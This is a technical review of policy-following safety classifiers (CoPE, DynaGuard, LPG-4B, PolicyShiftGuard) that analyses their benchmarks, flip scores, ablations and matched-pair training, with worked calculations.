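A paired flip score would help, but the paper doesn't report one. F1 can't replace it, because a classifier that ignores the policy can still get a high F1 on contradictory policies. Suppose that posts come in six equally common degrees of severity, and that there are five policies of increasing strictness. The mildest posts break none of them, the next mildest break only the strictest, and so on up to the worst posts, which break all five. That makes 30 combinations of severity and policy, of which 15 are violations. A classifier that always flags the three worst degrees will flag 15 combinations, and 3 +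 4 + 5 = 12 of them are violations. Its precision and recall are both 12/15, so its F1 is 0.80, but its paired flip score is zero because its decision on a post never changes with the policy.

Zhang and colleagues list CoPE among recent work on adapting models to custom criteria. They say that evaluations in this area rarely test directly whether a model's answers depend on the criterion.

CoPE-A's 91% on hate speech is well above the 0.80 in the invented example, but the policy-blind baseline for the real test set is unknown. It would be higher than 0.80 if many of the posts broke every policy, and lower if more of them broke some policies but not others.

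The held-out policies also closely resembled the training policies. The same team wrote both, in the same format and on the same seven subjects. Because the team chose the held-out policies at random from the variants, some may have differed from a training policy by a single deleted category. If that deletion changes 5% of the labels, a model that applies the training policy instead will still get 95% right. These tests are therefore much easier than a test with a policy on an unfamiliar subject would be. Willner nevertheless describes CoPE as able to label content by "any arbitrary set of criteria".

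### The missing comparison

If CoPE-A does follow its policies, the reason may be its roughly 60,000 labels, carefully written policies or capable base model, rather than the contradictions in its training data. An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures the effect, could show what the contradictions add. The team could have trained a second copy of Gemma 2 on the same number of labels under the seven seed policies alone, then tested both copies on the same held-out variants.

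Neither the paper nor the *CoPE-A* model card includes an ablation or a score for Gemma 2 without fine-tuning. There is a score for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, but it comes from a different company. ShieldGemma-9B is a closer comparison because it also comes from Gemma 2, and CoPE-A beat it on all five tests run on both models. But ShieldGemma differs in its training data as well as its policies. The *CoPE-A* card also lists the plain version of Gemma 2 as its base, not the instruction-tuned one used for ShieldGemma, so CoPE-A may have started with a weaker safety prior.

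There is still good reason to expect contradictory versions to help, since they increase the reward for reading the policy. But it is unknown whether they made a difference of one point or thirty.

### Do the extremes cover everything in between?

Chakrabarti and colleagues also claim that a model trained on both very permissive and very strict policies "learns to generalize to any intermediate position". Their example pairs a broad hate speech policy that prohibits even microaggressions (subtle slights) against many groups with a narrow one that prohibits only violent threats against a few.

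If policies differed only in strictness, a model could rank posts by severity, estimate how strict the policy is, and flag everything above the corresponding threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026) deliberately takes roughly this approach. It argues that most guard models struggle when platforms enforce their rules more or less strictly, and proposes a continuous risk score instead of the usual yes-or-no answer.

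But many policies that lie between the two extremes can't be placed on a single scale. Consider two of them:

- **Policy A** prohibits microaggressions and anything worse, but protects only religious groups.
- **Policy B** prohibits only violent threats, but protects every group.

Policy A prohibits a snide remark about Catholics but allows a threat against disabled people, and policy B does the reverse. A model can't reproduce A's labels by applying a cut-off on a scale of severity, because A prohibits the milder post and allows the worse one. To label both posts correctly, the model has to read which groups the policy protects.

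A model that learned only to estimate strictness would do well on the five main variants of each policy. In the example with six degrees of severity, it would get every label right and have a perfect paired flip score without understanding any of the definitions. It could perhaps estimate strictness just from the lengths of the policy's "Includes" and "Excludes" lists. The team's template puts prohibitions in the first and exceptions in the second, and their permissive variants have fewer or narrower prohibitions and more or broader exceptions.

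The small edits guard against this better, because dropping one protected group barely changes how strict a policy is overall but changes the label of posts about that group. But the team made these edits for only some of the seven subjects and doesn't say which.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also didn't test the claim about extremes. To do so, they would have had to train only on the most permissive and strictest policies and test on the ones in the middle. Instead, they built their training data around seed policies that were already in the middle and held out variants at random. Scores for each policy would at least have shown whether CoPE-A does worse at some levels of strictness than at others. They write that they report such scores, but the tables give only one set of figures per subject.

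### The second generation

In May 2026, Zentropi released a successor, CoPE-B-A4B. Its model card, *CoPE-B-A4B*, describes the same training method on a newer base model, Google's Gemma 4. The new model uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, which keeps it fast. Its limit on the combined length of policy and post rose from 8,000 tokens to 256,000, enough for Meta's entire 26,000-word policy. But a customer couldn't paste in all of Meta's rules and expect good results, because Zentropi warns that policies that try to apply several labels at once will not work.

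Zentropi also replaced its earlier labelling procedure with four passes of "LLM-assisted relabeling" and relabelled the test set. The card doesn't explain what happens in each pass or how much people check the labels.

Unlike the paper, the card includes the base model before fine-tuning:

| Subject (F1) | Gemma 4 before fine-tuning | CoPE-B-A4B | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
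| Violence | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Self-harm | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Harassment | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Drugs | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The whole fine-tuning process raised the average by 5 points, but the card doesn't report how much of that gain comes from contradictory policies. Fine-tuning helped most on toxicity and violence, made almost no difference on hate speech, and made the model worse on drugs and sexual content.

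The gain on toxicity could have two opposite explanations. Zentropi's definition is unusually narrow, and the general-purpose models flagged far too much under it. GPT-5.4 flagged every violation, but its precision was only 0.41. CoPE-B may have followed the definition it was given while GPT-5.4 applied the everyday meaning of "toxic", or CoPE-B may have learned Zentropi's definition from training on so many versions of it. One could test this by giving CoPE-B another company's definition of toxicity and checking whether its answers change to match.

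The test sets also seem to be very small. On drugs, toxicity and violence, every model's recall matches, after rounding, a fraction with a denominator of 30, 33 and 39 respectively, which suggests that these sets contain only that many violations. With so few, a handful of posts can move a score by several points, and the one-point difference between the average scores of CoPE-A and CoPE-B could easily be due to chance. CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from toxicity and violence. On the other five subjects, GPT-5.4 averages 0.84 and CoPE-B 0.82.

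Scores also depend heavily on the test set. CoPE-A's F1 on hate speech was 0.91 in the paper but 0.81 here, and on toxicity it fell from 0.90 to 0.77. On sexual content it rose from 0.89 to 0.95. The model was the same, so the differences must come from the posts, the policies, the labels or a mixture of these.

Zentropi states that no post or policy text in the test set appears in the training data. However, the model card for *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, a version that also accepts images, mentions an evaluation against the company's seven public reference policies, one for each subject. Both statements could be true if Zentropi kept those seven policies out of training. But if the test used only one policy per subject, no post about self-harm, for example, could have been tested under two policies that label it differently. A model that had memorised one definition for each subject could then have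 scored well without using the policies it was given.

Some of the advice on the cards also suggests that the wording of a policy matters more than it should. Zentropi recommends that customers rewrite policies they optimised for CoPE-A before using them with CoPE-B, because it says the new model picks up more of a policy's nuances. To address the decline on sexual content, it recommends writing a policy that better matches the customer's own labelled examples. This advice is sensible, but it means that customers may have to adjust a policy to the model before the model applies it well.

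Zentropi says CoPE-B's main improvement is better steerability, meaning the ability to follow different policies on the same content. This is close to what a paired flip score measures. The model card gives no figures for steerability. In it, Zentropi promises a separate benchmark, which it doesn't appear to have published yet. The card also refers readers to the original paper for ablation studies that the paper doesn't contain.

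No outside group seems to have published a test of either model's accuracy. ROOST, which promotes open-source safety tools and has added CoPE-B to its model community, reports from its own testing that the model answers in less than a second, in a single pass and without writing out any reasoning. ROOST gives no accuracy figures, but says that reliable benchmarks for safety models are lacking and that the problem is harder for models like CoPE-B because a benchmark has to cover policies that customers write themselves.

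## Is a large and varied supply of synthetic policies enough?

CoPE learned from perhaps a couple of hundred policies on seven subjects. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) instead used 40,000 generated policies on subjects as varied as refunds and emojis, so that memorising any one of them would be of little use.

The team, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, wanted a guard model that companies could use to supervise their chatbots. Their motivating example is Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A company may well want a rule against offering refunds, but no standard list of harms covers them.

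### From 500 rules to 40,000 policies

The team built its training data, called DynaBench, in five steps:

1. People wrote about 500 detailed rules. To keep the rules varied, the team gave the writers 25 general topics, such as tone, discounts and medical privacy law, and a list of 204 industries.
2. The team expanded these to 5,000 rules with the help of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then removed ambiguous or badly formed rules by hand.
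3. A program drew rules from this bank and combined them into policies. Some rules suit any company ("Do not discuss religion") and others only one industry. A typical policy has three or four rules, and the longest has around a hundred.
4. A language model paraphrased the rules in each policy, which brought the total to 40,000 unique policies.
5. A smaller language model wrote dialogues between an invented customer and an invented company's chatbot. Its instructions specified whether the customer tried to trick the chatbot and whether the chatbot broke a rule. Some of the violations follow part of a rule but not all of it.

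The 40,000 policies are less varied than they might seem. They average about six rules each, so a typical rule from the bank appears in roughly 50 of them, and all the rules derive from the original 500.

Synthetic policies can also contain odd combinations of rules. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a landscaping company's chatbot has one rule against emojis and another about calculating the hazards of electrical arc flashes. A model can dismiss the second rule from its topic alone, so a policy like this gives it little practice in telling apart two rules that both seem to apply.

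Many of the rules require an action instead of prohibiting one, for example "Provide the customer survey URL at the end of every conversation". In one training example, a health insurer's chatbot must warn anyone who mentions international travel that standard plans typically don't cover medical care abroad. A user announces a backpacking trip through Europe, and the chatbot recommends travel insurance partners without giving the warning. The dialogue looks harmless, and only someone who has read the rule can spot the violation. Examples like this are valuable because a classifier can't use a safety prior to label them correctly.

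### Labelling one rule at a time

Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o check each dialogue against one rule at a time, and counted the dialogue as a violation if the chatbot broke any rule. Judging a single rule is easier because the labeller knows what to look for. A model that reads the whole policy must also work out which rules are relevant and check each of them against every turn of the conversation. The team reports that general-purpose models judge best one rule at a time, so splitting up the policy probably gave better labels than GPT-4o would have produced in one pass. They could then use those labels to train a small model to judge dialogues against the whole policy.

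The first of the method's two weaknesses is that mistakes accumulate across rules. If the labeller wrongly sees a violation in 1% of its checks, a compliant dialogue has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being mislabelled under a policy of 10 rules, and about a 33% chance under a policy of 40.

The method also can't handle a rule that modifies another rule. On the gaming forum, rule B by itself prohibits the tip for unlimited ammunition. Nobody can violate rule C, the single-player exception, so the combined label is incorrectly "prohibited". The method works only if each rule contains its own exceptions, but real content policies often put them elsewhere.

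To check the labels, three people reviewed 743 training examples. The team deliberately chose hard ones, with a median of 10 rules and 6 conversational turns, compared with 4 and 2 in the full training set. The reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce, which is about 50% here because the sample had similar numbers of passes and failures:

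κ = (0.926 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.85.

That is good agreement for long policies, where errors have the most chances to accumulate. But only one person reviewed each example, so some disagreements may be the reviewer's mistakes.

### The test set and the results

The test set has 543 dialogues, which people planned by hand and wrote with the help of language models. None of its rules appear in the training set, and its policies are longer, with a median of 10 rules. In one dialogue, the policy prohibits revealing gym members' appointment times. A user asks for morning slots if a certain member has a session that day, and for afternoon slots otherwise. The chatbot complies, which violates the policy because its reply reveals whether the member has a session, even without mentioning it. In another dialogue, the policy prohibits bringing up tax haven topics such as shell companies. The chatbot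 recommends a business in the Caribbean that sells seashells, which the policy allows.

Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 examples from four safety datasets, whose labels they rewrote as simple policies. A third of the examples included written reasoning, so the finished model can either reason first or answer immediately. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

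| Model | DynaBench | Average of six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, answering immediately | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, does slightly better than DynaGuard on ordinary safety benchmarks but very badly on DynaBench. Being good at recognising standard harms evidently doesn't help much with a rule about survey links. The comparison puts the older guard models at a slight disadvantage, because their prompts weren't designed for such rules. For LlamaGuard3, the team had to paste the whole policy into an extra harm category called "Policy Violations".

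DynaGuard's lead over GPT-4o-mini is only 3 points and could be due to chance in a test of 543 dialogues. Other methods have also passed it since, if Wizwand's unverified table *Policy Violation Detection on DynaBench (test)* is right. It lists a December 2025 method that uses a model's internal activations and scores 86. Another Wizwand table, *Safety Classification on DynaBench (test)*, puts the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading classifier, at 66.4, below DynaGuard.

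To interpret these scores, it helps to know what a model would get by flagging everything. That depends on how many of the 543 dialogues are violations, which one can estimate from results in *LPG*. If a model makes E errors and correctly flags T violations, its F1 is 2T/(2T + E), so

T = E × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)).

DynaGuard-4B made 153 errors and had an F1 of 0.699, which means it correctly flagged about 178 violations. The plain Qwen3-4B made 234 errors and had an F1 of 0.230, which means it correctly flagged about 35. The test set must therefore contain at least 178 violations. It can contain at most 269, which is the 35 that Qwen3-4B caught plus 234 more if every error it made was a missed violation. Flagging everything would give an F1 between 0.49 and 0.66.

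DynaGuard-8B scores 73.1, which is above that range. Qwen3-8B scores 60.7, which is within it, and the fixed-taxonomy models score far below it because they miss most violations of unfamiliar rules.

The averages also hide serious failures. DynaGuard-8B got 73.4% of items wrong when the policy required factual knowledge, 60.7% when a rule had several clauses, and 53.4% when it had to count something. All three error rates are higher than a coin toss would give. The errors on multi-clause rules matter most for content moderation, where the correct label often depends on a definition or an exception.

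### What did the synthetic policies contribute?

Unlike the CoPE team, Hoover and colleagues trained versions of their model that each used different data. They used the smaller Qwen3-4B and tested each version on DynaBench and on WildGuard, a standard safety benchmark.

| Training data | WildGuard F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety data only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
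| Synthetic policies only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half and half, same total | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half and half, with twice as much fine-tuning data | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on safety data alone barely improved the score on DynaBench, even though those examples also included policies in the prompt. Training on synthetic policies raised it by almost 49 points. Part of that gain must come from practice with the format, since the training and test sets both contain business dialogues that language models helped to write. The base model also flagged very few violations, so its score could have risen a lot just from flagging more.

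The result on WildGuard is more impressive. Training on the synthetic policies raised F1 from 41.0 to 68.0, even though they contain no taxonomy of harms. Much of this gain came from reasoning. A version trained on the same policies with labels alone reached only 53.2 on WildGuard, although it did just as well on DynaBench (75.9). Even with reasoning, the model trained on synthetic policies scored nearly 12 points lower than the one trained on safety data.

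The full data mixture also raised DynaBench scores for other models. The average gain across model sizes was 22.5 points for Qwen3, 36.0 for Qwen2.5 and 21.3 for Llama 3.2.

None of this separates the effect of the number of policies from the effect of the number of examples. The team would have to train on the same number of dialogues with, say, 40, 400, 4,000 and 40,000 different policies. They trained on between 500 and 80,000 examples to see whether the data was varied enough for longer training, but they don't report the scores, and using more examples would normally have meant using more policies too.

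The best evidence that DynaGuard uses its policy comes from a different kind of test. IFEval is a benchmark of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in bullet points or in a particular file format. Hoover and colleagues had Ministral-8B, another small language model, answer the prompts. They gave DynaGuard the instructions as a policy, and whenever it flagged an answer, Ministral answered again using DynaGuard's explanation. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Replacing DynaGuard with any of three other guard models produced no improvement.

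DynaGuard caught 157 of the 232 answers that broke their instructions, and Ministral then repaired 32. DynaGuard also wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 good answers. It classified 78% of all the answers correctly, whereas a model that approved everything would have classified 57% correctly.

Whether an answer should be in bullet points depends on the instruction, so it would be hard for a model to get these results from the answers alone. However, the experiment didn't include DynaGuard's base model, Qwen3-8B, as a guard, so some of this ability may have come from the base model rather than from synthetic policies.

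### The deletion probe

*LPG*, a May 2026 paper from a team at Johns Hopkins University, challenged DynaGuard and introduced a rival model, the Latent Policy Guardrail. The team took dialogues that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules from the policy, so the correct label became "safe". They then counted how often each model changed its verdict to match.

| Model | Verdict turned to "safe" |
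|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

The paper concludes that specialised training "eroded" DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. On these figures, DynaGuard, which was trained on 40,000 policies, reacts less to a missing rule than a general-purpose model half its size.

The percentages are hard to compare, however, because the paper gives the denominator only as "the unsafe subset". This could mean every dialogue that violated the full policy, or only those that the model had flagged before the deletion. Under the first reading, a model that never flagged anything would score 100%, because all its verdicts after the deletion would be "safe".

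The difference matters a great deal for the plain Qwen3-4B, which hardly flags anything. *LPG*'s scores for the models with their full policies match its results on a modified version of the test set. On that version, the formula for T gives about 37 correctly flagged violations for Qwen3-4B, 117 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning and 100 for DynaGuard-8B. The modified set contains at least 125 violations, because DynaGuard-4B found that many.

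Qwen3-4B therefore already answered "safe" on at least 70% of the violations while the violated rules were still in the policy. If the denominator is all violations, deleting those rules lowered its share of "safe" answers to 64%, which would be very strange. The other reading seems more likely, and it makes Qwen3-4B look much worse:

| Model | Violations flagged under the full policy | Also correct after the deletion |
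|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | About 37 | About 24 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | About 117 | About 96 |
| DynaGuard-8B | About 100 | About 36 |

DynaGuard-8B gets both sides right more often than the plain Qwen3-4B, even though its percentage in the probe is lower. So the 64% is not good evidence that an untrained model follows policies better.

DynaGuard-8B does much worse against the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which flagged about as many violations but changed its verdict more than twice as often when the violated rules were removed. Faulty labels are unlikely to explain the gap. Policies average almost 14 rules, so a remaining rule will sometimes still prohibit a dialogue, but if this happened often, the reasoning model would have had trouble changing its verdict 82% of the time.

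The probe doesn't show whether training on synthetic policies eroded an ability, because it didn't test the same model before and after training. It included DynaGuard-8B but not Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard-8B comes from. It also left out DynaGuard-4B, which comes from Qwen3-4B and which *LPG* tested elsewhere. The paper describes DynaGuard as a non-reasoning guard model, so its authors probably didn't use the reasoning mode. If so, the gap between 82% and 36% may have more to do with reasoning than with training. The authors also had an interest in finding a weakness that their own model could fix.

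The modified test set provides some additional evidence. Half of its examples have their rules shuffled, and 30% of the violations have the violated rules deleted and the label changed to "safe". DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original test set to 59.5% on this one, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B fell only from 67.4% to 65.0%. The two models share a base, so DynaGuard's weakness is probably not due only to its base model.

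*LPG* attributes such drops to overfitting, claiming that DynaGuard was trained on this test set. This claim appears to be mistaken, since Hoover and colleagues kept the training and test rules separate. DynaGuard more likely struggles because its training included no examples of what happens when a rule is removed.

In the shuffling probe, which used another dataset, GuardSet-X, DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy (from 81.7% to 74.2%), the most of the four models tested. But its verdicts were more consistent across orderings (86.7%) than the plain Qwen3-4B's (79.6%), and almost as consistent as the reasoning version's (89.1%). Consistency is easier for a model that flags little, so these figures don't show which model applies its rules best. Still, a 7-point drop on 2,000 examples is too large to be noise, and a model that applied every rule properly would have lost no accuracy.

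### Why more policies might not help

If the content gives the label away, training offers almost no reward for reading the policy, and adding another 40,000 policies doesn't change that.

In DynaBench, a language model wrote each dialogue to fit a particular policy. Suppose a customer asks for a discount four times, and the chatbot refuses three times and then gives in. A classifier can predict that the chatbot broke a rule without seeing the policy. It will probably make the same prediction after someone deletes the rule against discounts, which is the failure that the deletion probe found. The insurance dialogue gives no such clue, so the dialogues don't always reveal their labels. Training a classifier on the dialogues without their policies would show how often they do, but neither team reports trying this.

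The obvious remedy is policy perturbation, which DynaBench's labels would make easy. GPT-4o had already judged every dialogue against each rule separately, so the team could have deleted the violated rules and worked out the new label without further labelling, but their paper doesn't describe doing this.

Other models share DynaGuard's problem. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues report that LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma overfit their training policies even though their prompts contained the policy definitions. Liu and colleagues propose perturbing the policies during training.

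### The Latent Policy Guardrail

The Johns Hopkins team changed both the training data and the form of the answer. Their model, LPG-4B, was also trained from Qwen3-4B. Its 40,041 training examples consist of 13,500 from DynaBench, 7,491 from GuardSet-X and 19,050 from general safety datasets. The team aimed never to show the model the same list of rules twice. For each general safety example, a program drew between 4 and 10 rules and shuffled them. In 30% of cases, it also added one or two rules from a different dataset to vary the wording within a single policy.

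LPG-4B must also give the number of the rule that an item breaks, as in "unsafe, policy 3", which requires finding the rule in a freshly shuffled list.

Before answering, the model works through two stages, one on the user's intent and one on the relevant rules. It learns these from explanations written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but performs them through 10 steps of internal computation instead of writing them out. The result of each step feeds into the next. The model took 0.7 seconds per item on average, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

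This training should help more with shuffled rules than with deleted ones. When the program drew rules for an unsafe example, it always included the ones the example violated. A request for drug-making instructions therefore always came with a rule against it, and the correct answer always began with "unsafe". The model can predict "unsafe" from the request alone, though it needs the policy to predict the "3" in "unsafe, policy 3". The paper describes no training examples in which the violated rule is missing.

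It would therefore be especially useful to know how LPG-4B does on the deletion probe, but *LPG* doesn't give a score for it. Nor does the card for the released model, Hugging Face's *LPG_4B*. The closest substitute is the modified DynaBench test set, where deletions affect only 10% to 15% of the items:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 72.2 | 58.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 71.8 | 56.6 |
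| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 65.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.1 | 26.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.5 | 53.2 |

LPG-4B has half as many parameters as DynaGuard-8B and beat it by 0.4 points of accuracy, or two dialogues out of 543. But this is a very small lead on a test designed around DynaGuard's weaknesses.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here. After the deletions, between 125 and 188 violations remain, so a model that always answered "safe" would score between 65% and 77%. Some of LPG-4B's advantage over DynaGuard-4B probably also comes from flagging less readily. On the original test set, LPG-4B had the higher accuracy (73.9% against 71.8%) but found only about 112 violations, compared with DynaGuard-4B's 178.

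The team's own experiments give some evidence that the new training data helps. A version of LPG-4B without the internal reasoning steps scored 68.1% on the modified test set, almost 9 points higher than DynaGuard-4B, which has the same base model and also answers immediately. The team gives no F1 for this version, so it isn't clear whether it follows the rules better or just flags less.

LPG-4B's accuracy on GuardSet-X was 96.9%, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but only LPG-4B had trained on other examples from that dataset. On PolicyGuardBench, a set of web-agent tasks that the team kept out of training, LPG-4B's F1 was 77.9 and DynaGuard-4B's was 77.0.

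The DynaGuard team doesn't seem to have replied. Hoover and colleagues last revised their preprint in October 2025, seven months before the criticism appeared, and the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version doesn't mention deleted or reordered rules. Both teams have released their models, so anyone could run the missing comparison by giving Qwen3-4B, DynaGuard-4B and LPG-4B the same violations, once with the violated rule in the policy and once without it, and counting how often each model gets both versions right.

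## What do matched pairs add to the training?

A matched pair is the same content under two policies, one that allows it and one that prohibits it. These pairs can be used for training as well as testing, and Song and colleagues did both in July 2026. Theirs is the most direct published experiment on matched pairs, because they trained an image classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, on 1,908 of them and reported its scores before and after that stage.

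### Recording facts, then applying rules

To build a matched pair, a developer has to know the correct label under both policies. The DynaGuard team had a language model judge each dialogue against each rule. Song and colleagues instead had three vision-language models (language models that also accept images) answer simple questions about each image, such as whether anyone has a visible tattoo, whether there is beef, and whether the picture comes from a news report or a historical archive. The majority answer to each question is stored as a fact, and a one-line program for each policy turns the facts into a label.

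Some facts about an image can trigger a block, and others can exempt it. A general social media policy blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. A policy for schools blocks it without exception. The first policy therefore allows a war photograph from an archive and the second blocks it, and the label is known to flip because of the exemption for historical records.

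The benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 28 such policies in seven risk categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural sensitivity, privacy, and text within images. Suppose that someone uploads a photograph of a beef hamburger. The five cultural policies treat it as follows:

| Policy | What it blocks | Hamburger |
|---|---|---|
| Western mainstream | Offensive gestures | Allowed |
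| Halal and kosher | Pork, alcohol | Allowed |
| Traditional Japanese | Tattoos, taboo acts, offensive gestures | Allowed |
| Hindu | Beef, taboo acts, offensive gestures | Prohibited |
| Global advertising | All of the above | Prohibited |

Each prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the correct label is "prohibited" if any of the seven blocks the image.

Once the facts about each image are recorded, labeling the images for a new policy requires no further annotation. But a rule can only combine the recorded facts, not redefine them. A policy that prohibited tattoos only on the face would require asking a new question about every image. PolicyShiftBench therefore tests whether a model can identify what a policy blocks and exempts, but it is a weak test of whether the model can follow an unusual definition.

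The labels also depend on the three models seeing correctly. They agreed unanimously on 97.5% of about 476,000 answers, but that figure probably overstates how reliable they are, because most of the questions must have had obvious answers, such as whether a hamburger has a licence plate. Human reviewers judged 95% of the final labels reasonable. When people answered without seeing the label, they matched it 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other.

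Another risk is that a policy's text and its program don't quite match, which matters because the classifier receives only the text. A single recorded fact, "cultural taboo act", covers shoes on a tatami mat, chopsticks standing upright in rice and passing things with the left hand. So the program for the Hindu policy blocks a picture of upright chopsticks, although the policy's text gives showing the soles of the feet and using the left hand as its examples.

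### Two stages of training

Song and colleagues started from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model. The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 examples under 16 policies. The label depends on the policy in 2,000 of these examples, and the other 1,000 are clear cases, half safe and half unsafe. The researchers shuffle the seven policies and their identifiers in each prompt. The model outputs "false" for an allowed image and "true" plus the number of the violated category for a prohibited one.

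The second stage uses the 1,908 matched pairs, each made up of one image and two prompts. To add variety, the team wrote 14 auxiliary policies for this stage, including ones for a nightlife site, a museum archive and a cosplay convention.

Ordinary training scores each answer by itself. The second stage adds a pairwise loss, which compares the model's two answers about the same image:

L = max(0, m − [s(blocking) − s(permitting)]).

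Here s is the score that the model gives to the answer "unsafe" under each policy, and m is a margin chosen in advance. The loss is zero only if the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the permitting policy by at least m. With m = 1, the hamburger might produce these losses over the course of training:

| Score under the Hindu policy | Score under the halal policy | Difference | Loss |
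|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The model in the top row ignores the policy. It can't reduce its loss by scoring hamburgers higher in general, because that raises both scores equally and leaves the difference at zero. A safety prior cancels out in the same way.

But the pairwise loss isn't enough by itself. If the model answers "unsafe" whenever its score is above zero, it wrongly blocks the hamburger under the halal policy even in the bottom row. The team therefore kept the ordinary loss, which penalises that answer, and added two terms, one for the safe-or-unsafe decision and one for the category number.

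Matched pairs would reward a model for using the policy even without the pairwise loss, but the loss makes the signal more direct. Experiments need to test whether the more direct signal is useful.

### Scoring the flips

Song and colleagues measure success with a paired flip score they call the Policy Shift Score. They group the test prompts by image and risk category. Within each group, they form every pair of prompts with opposite correct labels and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both prompts right. A group's score is its share of correct pairs, and the final score is the average over groups, which keeps images with many prompts from dominating the result.

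The hamburger has two blocking prompts and three permitting ones, giving 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. A model whose only mistake is blocking the hamburger under the Japanese policy gets four of the six pairs right, for a flip score of 67%. A model that always blocks has a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 57%, but its flip score is 0.

A model that answered by independent coin flips would get both sides of a pair right about 25% of the time (½ × ½). If it answered "unsafe" with any other probability q, it would score lower, at q(1 − q). A flip score well below 25% therefore means that a model mostly repeats its answer when the policy changes. A score near 25% is ambiguous without the model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger version of the same base model, has a flip score of 27.4, barely above chance, but its accuracy of 62% shows that it isn't just guessing.

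### The results

Half of PolicyShiftBench uses the 16 policies from the first stage of training, and the other half uses 12 held-out policies. Each half has 500 prompts whose correct label is "allowed" and 500 whose correct label is "prohibited".

| Model | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | Flip score, familiar | Flip score, held-out | Flip score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
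| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.9 | 56.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 |

Training on fewer than 7,000 examples raised the 7B model's average flip score from 4.8 to 72.1. A shortcut that ignores the policy can't explain this improvement. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the best of the models that the team didn't train, scored 50.6 and took about 6 seconds per image, while PolicyShiftGuard-7B took 0.16 seconds.

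The scores for each stage give a more complicated picture of what matched pairs add than the team's abstract, which says that the ablations confirm the pairs to be "essential for stable policy adaptation".

### What did the second stage contribute?

The 7B model's average flip score was already about 70 after the first stage, and the second stage raised it by less than 2 points. For the 3B model, the second stage added about half a point. These averages conceal larger movements in both directions:

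| Model | F1, average | Flip score, familiar policies | Flip score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after the first stage | 72.9 | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| 7B after both stages | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| 3B after the first stage | 65.8 | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| 3B after both stages | 66.7 | 79.0 | 50.5 |

At 7B, the second stage raised the flip score by 13 points on held-out policies but lowered it by 9 points on familiar ones. That trade-off could suit a developer whose customers write their own policies. In the other model, at 3B, the second stage slightly lowered the flip score on held-out policies.

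The most quoted ablation looks more favourable, but mostly because the second stage does damage without the pairwise loss. Removing that loss lowered the 7B model's average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2 and the 3B model's from 66.7 to 56.1. Models that skipped the second stage altogether scored 72.9 at 7B and 65.8 at 3B, so training on the pairs without the pairwise loss was considerably worse than not training on them at all. Of the 17.7-point gap at 7B, only 4 points are an improvement on the first stage.

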